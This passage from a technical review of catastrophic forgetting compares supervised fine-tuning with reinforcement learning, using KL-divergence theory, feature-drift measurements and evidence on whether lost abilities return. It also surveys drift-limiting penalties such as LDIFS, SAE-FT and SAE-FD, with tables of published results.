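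If we sample from this model and throw away the wrong answers, A makes up 0.3/0.4 = 75% of what is left and B makes up 25%. The KL divergence of this reweighted model from the base, with the new model first, is

0.75 × log(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.1) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92

SFT on a teacher that always gives the same answer leads somewhere else.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C | D | KL from the base |
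|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reweighted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Copies B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

The last three models are all correct every time, but the one that copies B is two and a half times as far from the base as the reweighted one. No model that is always correct can be nearer than the reweighted one. For any such model q, with base model $\pi_0$ and reweighted model $\pi_0^{*}$,

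$$KL(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = KL(q\,\|\,\pi_0^{*}) - \log 0.4$$

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q is the reweighted model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the perfect model closest to the base model in this sense. Their proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the correct answers and then fitting the model to them. It assumes that the set of answers is finite and that the models belong to a mathematically convenient class (an exponential family) that includes a perfect model. It also assumes that each fit is exact or that the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a class, which may prevent exact convergence.

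The assumption about fitting also matters, because real training takes a small step and then samples again. If a model has a separate score for each answer, policy gradient raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. In the example, A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's, so the ratio of their probabilities grows, whereas reweighting would keep it at 3 to 1. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that without a KL penalty their model of RL ends up with only the correct strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example, only A would remain, with a KL of 1.20. They get the reweighted solution by keeping a very small penalty.

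RL may not reach the correct model nearest to the base model, but it favours correct answers to which the base model already gave high probability. It is therefore unlikely to end up at B, while SFT will end up there if the teacher does.

The theorem also uses KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), whereas KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) best predicted forgetting. The second is infinite if fine-tuning reduces a wrong answer's probability to zero. If C and D instead keep a probability of 0.01 each, it is 1.72 for the reweighted model and 2.87 for one that nearly always answers B. The reweighted model is closer to the base model in both directions, so the choice of direction probably matters little here.

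### Fresh answers and stale ones

In the ParityMNIST experiment, SFT forgot less than RL when its labels were made the same way as the reweighted model. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues took the base network's probabilities for the five correct digits, rescaled them to add up to 1 and sampled the labels from the result. SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs matched RL, so RL's advantage in this small network came from the answers it trained on, which SFT could use equally well.

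If the same were true of language models, SFT on a base model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Retaining by Doing* with self-SFT, sampling five answers per prompt from the base model and training on the correct ones. Self-SFT caused much more forgetting than RL and a far larger KL divergence.

The model had therefore moved far from the base even though all its training text came from the base. This is probably because five answers cover very few of the ways to word a solution, so the model learned to copy those particular texts. In ParityMNIST, by contrast, each image has only five correct answers, so the nearest distribution is much easier to learn from samples.

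Chen and colleagues found that fresh samples helped in iterative SFT, where the current model writes new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. On instruction following and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL.

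The researchers also removed other parts of GRPO. Dropping its KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, reduced the gains but still caused little forgetting in most cases. The models may have forgotten little partly because they learned less, but that does not fully explain it. On Countdown puzzles, REINFORCE raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 11.9 points and SFT by 10.4, but the model's average score on other tasks stayed level after REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 points after SFT.

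Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that training on the model's own answers protects it from forgetting, but they look at its distance from an ideal model with both the old and the new abilities, rather than its distance from the base model. SFT minimises the KL divergence with the ideal model as the first argument, which heavily penalises missing anything the ideal model would do. RL puts the trained model first, which penalises doing things the ideal model would not do. One might expect RL to forget more, because it can concentrate on the new task without a large penalty for dropping the old one.

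That did happen in a simulation where a single bell curve represented the whole model. By the time the curve covered most of the new task, the RL-style objective had lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old task and the SFT-style one had lost 0.64. The RL-style objective lost less when the model had two curves, one for old abilities and one for new. It moved the second curve and left the first largely intact, while the SFT-style objective lost 0.12 of the old overlap.

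This is a useful illustration but weak evidence about language models. It requires old and new abilities to be in separate parts of the model, and even the RL version began to forget when the new task was far enough from the old one. The link between RL and this direction of KL depends on the KL penalty, which made little difference in most of the real experiments.

### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of what each method preserves. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes its strategy preferences on another by an amount that depends on how similarly it represents the two problems.

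They prove that RL with a very small KL penalty keeps the strategies that work on the most training problems, with similar problems counting for more. The model uses those strategies in the same relative proportions as the base model. SFT keeps only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated most often. Suppose algebra and search both solve every training problem, but the teacher always uses algebra. RL keeps both, but SFT keeps only algebra, so the SFT model will fail on a later puzzle that needs search. RL can fail in the same way if algebra works on every training problem and search works on only some of them.

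To compare this with real models, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. Both SFT models learned from the same 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
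| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

RL also caused forgetting, as Qwen's last two scores show, but usually much less than SFT. After SFT, Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because the Qwen teacher's strategies were closer to those the Qwen student already tended to use. If so, the amount of forgetting SFT causes depends on how well the teacher and student match.

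That is plausible, but Gemma, unlike the other student, had already been instruction-tuned and so had more to lose. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma teacher would help separate these explanations. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate, as in the crosscoder comparison of SFT and RL.

Dropped strategies alone cannot explain some of the losses. Both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing should get about half the answers right, so they had evidently stopped answering in a form the test accepts.

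There is some direct evidence that RL narrows a model's choice of strategies. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the RL answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers, although the base model may use some of these strategies too rarely to show up in 16 samples. They did not count strategies after SFT, so the theory's main contrast, between RL and SFT, still needs a direct test.

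Copying a teacher can cause forgetting even when the teacher is always right. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a simple linear model that chooses between two answers, each with several equally correct wordings, as "4" and "four" are for the same number. The teacher prefers certain wordings. As SFT copies this preference, it also changes the scores of those wordings on prompts where they would be wrong. The model then makes mistakes on an old task it had mastered. Policy gradient rewards every correct wording equally, and a model trained this way doesn't make those mistakes.

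The proof requires a model that starts with no preference among wordings and a teacher whose preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. It also uses an exact form of policy gradient that averages over every possible answer. Real RL samples only a few answers, so the model can pick up a preference by chance.

### Supervised fine-tuning that hardly forgets

The learning rate complicates all of these comparisons. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for self-SFT, the model forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. They concluded that SFT has to trade accuracy on the new task against keeping old abilities.

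*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that the trade-off between learning a new task and retaining other abilities can nearly disappear with better settings. In Chen and colleagues' study, SFT had caused the most forgetting when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU, with scores on other tasks falling by 38.5 points. Joshi and colleagues repeated this case with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU with essentially no forgetting. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so the model can learn the task through many small steps.

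The result was similar when Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use software tools. The gentler of two SFT runs scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a broad set of old ones. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the run that did worse on the old tasks. Gentle settings also let a model learn chemistry and then tool use without losing its chemistry skills.

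Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answer and a copy that has seen a correct solution supplies the target probabilities for each token. Models trained this way kept old abilities over a wider range of settings than models trained with SFT. But they could still forget badly when the settings were chosen only for performance on the new task, so training a model on its own text does not guarantee that it keeps its abilities.

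These results weaken the claim that SFT forgets because its training answers don't come from the model itself. They may still be consistent with the link between KL and forgetting, because gentle SFT may also end close to the base model. Gentle settings also don't seem to work everywhere. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates down to 10⁻⁵ and batches as small as 16, and SFT still forgot more than RL at the same accuracy, though even lower learning rates might have closed the gap.

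In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Shi and colleagues of the crosscoder study, also found little forgetting after SFT. They trained Gemma-2-2B on mathematics, summarisation or translation for one pass at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They report that scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA typically changed by between −3% and +1%. The largest fall was 4.5 points, on TruthfulQA after training on summaries. Training on the full mathematics set raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 11.2% to 32.2%, while MMLU fell by only 0.4 points, so the model learned the new task and still forgot little.

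However, Gemma-2-2B is a base model without instruction tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models mostly lose skills they gained in later training, and Gemma-2-2B had few of these to lose. The two tests also don't measure instruction following or programming, both of which fell sharply after SFT in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

Severe forgetting is still easy to produce. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points after SFT. It also points out that some requests need old and new skills together, such as solving a mathematics problem and writing the answer only in lowercase letters. A model that has lost either skill fails the whole request.

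### The missing link to features

None of these results explains why Shi and colleagues, using crosscoders, found a long tail of changed features after SFT but a short one after RL. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem covers only the probabilities of answers, not activations. Cheng and colleagues and Liang and colleagues analyse simplified models that do have internal representations, but their proofs hold those representations fixed. SFT and RL still differ in what they forget in these models, so the difference there does not require any change in features.

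The KL divergence doesn't measure how much the features change, since either can change without the other. Deriving the change in features from the KL divergence would require showing how training spreads a given change in the outputs across the layers, and no published work seems to have done this.

The circuit comparison by Rojas Nunez and colleagues does not establish the link either. RL learned the new task more slowly than SFT in their experiment, so some of the difference may arise because RL learned less. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger KL on the new task harms old knowledge, but they mention limited capacity and interference between representations as possible reasons.

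A model may need few new features to write one of its own answers more often, and more to imitate unfamiliar text. But Yu and colleagues found no new features after SFT on a teacher's answers, so imitation alone does not always produce them.

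## Is an ability lost when its features shrink?

An ability is not necessarily lost when its features shrink. In several experiments, a model lost much of its accuracy on a task and then regained it after a few training updates, or after researchers removed a single direction from each weight change. But none of these experiments measured decoder norms, so we can't use them to determine what happened to any particular feature with an NRN near 0.

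### Three readings of a feature near zero

Shi and colleagues describe features with an NRN near 0 after SFT as suppressed or abandoned, but a suppressed feature could come back and an abandoned one might not. If a cooking feature has a norm of 1 in the base model and almost 0 in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model may no longer represent cooking at all. It may still represent cooking, but too weakly for the crosscoder to register, especially as the L1 penalty pushes short vectors to zero. Or it may represent cooking in another way, such as with separate features for baking and frying.

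Four kinds of test can help to tell these cases apart.

| Test | Result that suggests the concept survived | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: train a simple classifier to read the concept from the activations | The classifier works on the fine-tuned model | The model may not use what the classifier reads |
| Relearning: retrain briefly on the old task | The ability returns faster than in a model that never had it | Without that comparison, the task may just be easy |
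| Steering: add the feature's old direction back | The old behaviour returns | A strong push can cause behaviour the model never had |
| Prompting: ask in another way | The model answers correctly | A failure shows little |

Probing classifiers can also show whether a concept has weakened or moved. If a classifier trained on the base model still works on the fine-tuned model, the concept has probably kept its direction. If only a newly trained classifier works, its direction has probably changed.

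In an early study, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer model on English and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two copies by interpolating their weights. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 80% with those of a feature in the next model.

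Only 959 features of the original model, about 6% of its dictionary, persisted into either copy, and 481 of those were also in the merged model. A feature for assigning variables survived throughout. A feature for Python's error handling "disappeared" in the Lua model, but its closest match there had a correlation of 41% and was also active on many other tokens, so the concept may have become part of a broader feature. An unknown share of the other losses came from the autoencoders, since two dictionaries trained on the same model also differ.

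### Early evidence from small models

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, amplifies a different one, or adds a thin "wrapper" that changes what the model does with the original one. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1.

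Models with little earlier practice at counting b's seem to have learned a wrapper, a small change that hides the old ability without removing it. After fine-tuning, they stopped giving correct counts of a's, but a probe could still read those counts from their activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made the models count a's well again and made them worse at counting b's. Retraining also restored the old ability in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

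The researchers also trained small language models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. After one of the fine-tuning methods, 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models on twists for 30 steps, after which 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each model may have been tested on only 16 stories. The difference would then be 9 stories against 5, which could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence of a difference, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell in the fine-tuned models to a level that the controls never reached.

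When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, however, the probes recovered less of the old information in some cases. This matters for the comparison of SFT and RL, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL.

### Abilities that return after a little training

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of a model that got worse at a task but kept most of the knowledge behind it. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on data about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

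To see what was left, they retrained the model on questions about half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% when they retrained it after those 150 steps of training on the new people, and still 96% when they did so at the end of that training. The facts were random, so retraining on one half could not have taught the model the other half. Those 150 steps also changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that the steps undid the model's training in how to answer.

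Zheng and colleagues saw similar reversals in larger models. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because a model that had never had safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) provides a stronger test on a current model. Sheikh used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct mathematics solutions. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After 20 more updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, the version trained on repeated solutions solved only 59.3%, while the other was unharmed.

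Sheikh first tried to recover the lost accuracy without training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too soon. This closed 41% of the gap between the two versions. Sheikh had decided in advance to count a recovery of less than half as lost ability. But five training updates on mathematics solutions then closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on reasoned answers to general chat prompts, with almost no mathematics in them, did equally well. The model had evidently kept its mathematical ability but no longer tended to reason to the end. A prompt's failure to recover an ability is therefore poor evidence that the ability is gone.

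Newly taught skills may be less durable. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could barely do before, but after the same 20 updates it no longer got the answers right. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the skill was erased or hidden.

### How training can hide a fact without erasing it

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for this kind of forgetting in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Questions about the same kind of fact, such as a person's home town, resemble each other, so training a model on new people also shifts its activations for people it had already learned about. If all the new answers come from one group of towns, all these activations shift towards that group.

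A transformer also rescales activations to a standard length before using them. Suppose the model represents two old facts as (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which become (1, 0) and (−1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Training then adds (0, 4) to both. The activations are now (3, 4) and (−3, 4), each with length 5, and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Training left the first coordinate, which distinguishes the facts, at 3 and −3, but its size after rescaling fell by 40%, from 1 to 0.6.

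When a small transformer was trained on new facts alone, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. A shift shared across the facts explains the collapse, because subtracting it from the model's output scores removed the collapse entirely. Recall partly recovered because the shift eventually made the new facts harder to tell apart too, so training reduced it. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact and appears to be a real loss.

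Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts recovered by itself when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the makers of real products. They then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction had no effect. Since this involved no retraining, the model could not have relearned the facts. However, the result comes from only one pretrained model.

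Crosscoders read the residual stream before this rescaling, so they might still represent the old facts at full strength. The crosscoder could capture the shared shift in a new feature or in the constant vector it adds for each model. Recall could then collapse even though no feature has an NRN near 0.

### What reinforcement learning restores

RL can also bring back abilities that SFT has damaged. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. To see whether the models' arithmetic transferred, they also tested them with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13.

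For Llama 3.2 11B, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140, and then fell while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Formatting errors had levelled off by checkpoint 50, so they don't explain the fall. RL recovered part of the lost accuracy, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it rarely beat the early peak. The researchers suggest that RL needs a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from, and at those checkpoints the model got roughly 40% to 80% right.

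They found a similar pattern after SFT on reasoning traces followed by RL on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on six tests outside mathematics peaked at 55.3, fell to 51.1 after SFT and rose to 54.6 after RL. But RL did not restore every ability. The score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 61.4 to 52.1 and recovered only to 52.3. Two of the other scores ended higher than they were when the average peaked.

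### Rotation and magnitude

Jin and colleagues also examined how the weights changed. Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The singular vectors are the columns of $V$, which are the input directions the matrix responds to, and the columns of $U$, which are the output directions it writes to. Each singular value in $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the connection between an input direction and its output direction. Two matrices can have the same singular values and do different things. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 2 and 1, and so does one that doubles the second and leaves the first unchanged.

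In the fine-tuned models, the singular values changed by at most about 0.005, and restoring the earlier ones had almost no effect on accuracy. Restoring the earlier singular vectors changed accuracy much more, and in Llama it brought back some of the ability lost during supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's accuracy under the changed rule was less sensitive to restoring the vectors.

This experiment shows that a large change in behaviour can leave the singular values almost unchanged. The restoration results show less than they seem to. The singular values had barely moved, so restoring them could have had little effect, and restoring all the vectors nearly restores the old weights.

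The NRN has a similar limitation, because it doesn't measure changes in a feature's direction. This is only an analogy, since singular vectors of weights are not features, but it is a good reason to report the angle between a feature's two decoder vectors alongside its NRN.

### When the scoring hides the ability

A program commonly scores a multiple-choice test either by checking the answer the model writes or by picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The second method can underrate a model that has learned to reason at length before answering. For example, such a model might give a probability of 97% to opening with some reasoning, 0.7% to answering "A" at once and 0.8% to answering "B" at once. The program would record B, even if the model would have reached A after reasoning.

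Shi and colleagues ran their five non-mathematical tests with a public tool, the LM Evaluation Harness. They say they followed standard protocols but don't specify the scoring method. By default, the tool scores these tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. If they used this default, the models couldn't write out their reasoning before answering. This could explain some of the SFT model's collapse on CommonsenseQA, though the RL models also learned to write out reasoning and their scores held up.

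The scores also suggest a problem. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has learned the answer to a question or guesses at random. Its score should then be the share of answers it has learned plus its correct guesses on the rest, and the most it can forget is the share it had learned before fine-tuning. The following percentages are this maximum, calculated from the base models' scores.

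| Test | Known by Qwen3-4B | Known by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 72 |
| HeadQA | 9–15 | 12–17 |
| SciQ | 71 | 83 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15 | 23 |

Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% of the problems in MATH500, so it can surely answer more than 5% of the school science questions in OpenBookQA. The scoring probably missed much of its science knowledge. The table may also explain why nearly all of Qwen3-4B's forgetting appeared on SciQ, since SciQ was the only test on which that model's starting score was high enough to fall much.

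Written answers can also understate a model's knowledge. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found a 3.0-point loss on common-sense questions in all 12 fine-tuned versions. On the same questions with a more constrained answer format, the models gained 1.7 points.

They also found that many answers lacked the final line that the scoring program required. One Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 92.9 to 83.3 after fine-tuning. Among answers that included the line, the score was 96.0 before fine-tuning and 95.8 after, so most of the apparent loss came from formatting. This comparison may slightly understate the real loss, because the model may be more likely to omit the line on harder questions.

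Comparing probabilities can also miss a real loss if the comparison covers only the final answer. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes training that deliberately weakened a model's reasoning. The model became less likely to write the correct solution but more likely to give the correct final answer when asked for it directly. In a small case study of eight problems that the model had begun to get wrong, the correct solution had become less likely for all eight, but the correct final answer had not become less likely for any of them.

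Even with consistent scoring, testing one checkpoint may not be enough to tell whether an ability is lost. According to *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), correct answers appear and disappear during training, so a model may have solved a "forgotten" problem only a few checkpoints earlier.

A simple first check on the SFT and RL models that Shi and colleagues trained would be to repeat the five tests with written answers, let the models reason before they answer, and count badly formatted answers separately. If the SFT model's CommonsenseQA score returned to near 77.6, it would have lost little knowledge despite its missing features.

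## Does limiting the change protect old abilities?

Feature drift and forgetting often occur together, but that doesn't show that drift causes forgetting. A more direct test is to limit how much the features change during fine-tuning. If drift causes forgetting, a model whose features change less should forget less. The comparison is fair only if the model still learns the new task, because a model could also keep its old abilities by not learning anything new.

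Researchers have tried limiting changes to weights, activations, sparse features and outputs. As of December 2026, none of these experiments seems to have measured decoder norms. They therefore test whether drift in activations or feature strengths causes forgetting, and give only indirect evidence about the NRN tails that Shi and colleagues found.

### An activation penalty in vision models

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ten classification tasks, one at a time. Their method, LDIFS, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

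$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Phi_{ft}(x_i) - \Phi_{base}(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ is a list of the model's activations from several layers on training image $x_i$. The paper calls these raw activations "features", but they don't come from a sparse dictionary. Penalising only the last layer was not effective.

To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations for tasks outside the fine-tuning data. They compared LDIFS with unpenalised fine-tuning and with L2SP, an older method that penalises the distance between the old and new weights. The table shows their results averaged over the ten fine-tuning tasks.

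| Penalty | Accuracy on the new task | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| Distance between weights (L2SP) | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| Distance between activations (LDIFS) | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Compared with fine-tuning without a penalty, LDIFS lowered accuracy on the new task in six of ten cases, by at most 0.7 points, and raised it in the other four. The weights moved further under LDIFS than under L2SP, but the activations moved less and the model kept more of its old abilities. Preserving those abilities therefore did not require keeping the changes to the weights small.

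However, the measure of forgetting favours LDIFS, because a linear classifier's only input is the activations, and its accuracy can't change if they don't. The more informative result is that a penalty applied only to satellite photographs also preserved activations on pictures of animals, vehicles and road signs.

LDIFS can work even though Shenfeld and colleagues found that activation change is a mediocre predictor of forgetting. Some changes in activations may be harmless, but a penalty on all of them also limits the harmful ones.

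### Keeping CLIP's sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* introduces a more selective penalty, SAE-FT. It uses an SAE trained on the original CLIP and then frozen. If fine-tuning changes an image's activation by $\Delta x$ and the strength of feature $k$ by $\Delta f_k$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\Big\|\Delta x - \sum_k \Delta f_k\, d_k\Big\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,f_k^{base}=0} |f_k^{ft}|$$

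where $d_k$ is the feature's decoder vector and $p$ is the size of the dictionary. The first term penalises any change that the old features cannot describe. The second penalises features that were inactive on that image before fine-tuning. On a picture of a fire engine, the model can strengthen an active "ladder" feature without incurring the second penalty, but it can't switch on an unrelated feature for free. The autoencoder always uses exactly 16 features per image, so discouraging new ones also discourages the loss of old ones.

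The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested it on four variants of that set, such as drawings of the same objects. They compared SAE-FT with a plain L2 penalty, which limits the squared distance between old and new activations. Feature overlap is the number of features active both before and after fine-tuning, divided by the number active at least one of those times.

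| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the four variants | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.19 |
| Plain L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.78 |

Either penalty prevented most of the damage. SAE-FT kept clearly more of the old features than the L2 penalty did, but their accuracy was almost the same, and they tied at 87.8% on four other image datasets. Once the penalty had limited the overall drift, keeping more individual features made little difference to these scores.

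SAE-FT did better on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP performs poorly. It scored 38.1 on the shifted test data, against 34.7 for the L2 penalty, though its score varied by 1.6 between runs. The method is also sensitive to how many dictionary features are active per image. With 32 instead of 16, and no retuning of the penalty, accuracy on one ImageNet variant fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, close to the 71.3% of ordinary fine-tuning.

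Features can also stay in place while the classifier that uses them changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) taught a pretrained image model 100 classes in ten groups. After each group, they trained an SAE on stored images, and later penalised changes in its feature strengths. With penalties from all earlier groups, accuracy on a group still fell by 46 points from its peak. When they also trained the model to classify the stored images, it fell by 20 points. Changes in the classifier probably caused part of the forgetting, although the penalty may have been too weak to keep the features from changing.

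Faber and colleagues' own method, SAGA, penalises changes in the activation along the directions the SAE is most sensitive to. It was more accurate than matching feature strengths in four of five experiments. The two penalties differed in strength, so this result doesn't establish which directions matter.

### Penalising feature drift in language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) brought this approach to language models in *SAE-FD*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying financial news, completing code and simplifying German text. After each task, they stored the model's activations on 200 examples. During later tasks, they encoded the old and new activations with a frozen SAE and penalised changes both in the overall direction of the list of feature strengths and in the strength of any feature that had been active.

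Llama 2 7B Chat lost an average of 18.5 points on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence with no protection, but only 0.46 with SAE-FD. Some of the published methods used for comparison had different training schedules, so SAE-FD's lead over them is uncertain.

A more useful comparison replaces the sparse features with raw activations. On Vicuna, forgetting was 0.69 points with sparse features and 0.96 with raw activations, and on Mistral it was 1.47 and 3.33. Sparse features did better on both models, but raw activations also kept forgetting low. The strength of the penalty mattered about as much as the choice of features. On Llama 2, forgetting was 2.38 points with a fixed strength and 0.46 with one that adjusted during training.

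Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, ran a broader test on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their penalty leaves small changes alone:

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i\,\max(0,\;\delta_i - \varepsilon)^2$$

The drift $\delta_i$ is the average absolute change in the strength of feature $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed drift. The number $p_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to protect the feature, and $F$ is the number of features. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a fully protected cooking feature that drifts by 0.3 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum, while one that drifts by 0.05 adds nothing.

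One version stores no old data. It protects the features that the new task uses little and measures their drift on the new task's text. The other stores 200 examples from each earlier task and protects every feature on those examples. The table compares both with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA, which adds a small, separate set of weights for each task. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. Each cell gives the average score just after learning a task, then the average drop in score by the end of the sequence. Scores range from 0 to 100.

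| Method | TRACE, Gemma | MedCL, Gemma | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56.4 / 18.5 | 66.7 / 18.5 | 60.7 / 5.1 |
| EWC | 58.4 / 6.0 | 65.3 / 17.6 | 57.8 / 1.4 |
| Feature penalty, no stored data | 58.0 / 4.1 | 63.5 / 13.4 | 62.0 / 4.5 |
| Feature penalty, stored examples | 57.0 / 1.2 | 66.2 / 4.2 | 61.3 / 1.1 |
| SAE-FD | 59.1 / 2.5 | 62.3 / 10.5 | 60.6 / 0.9 |
| O-LoRA | 64.8 / 2.1 | 57.6 / 6.7 | 62.8 / 2.7 |

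With stored examples, the feature penalty prevented most of the forgetting in all three experiments, and the models learned new tasks about as well as they did without protection. This is the best evidence so far that limiting drift inside a language model protects what it has learned.

The result is weaker evidence that sparse features in particular matter. This version of the penalty holds the readings of all the dictionary's features in place, using their values before the SAE sets weak readings to zero. There are more readings than dimensions in the residual stream, so fixing all the readings generally fixes the activation too. The penalty is therefore close to an ordinary activation penalty with some tolerance, and Ning and colleagues did not include an ordinary one for comparison.

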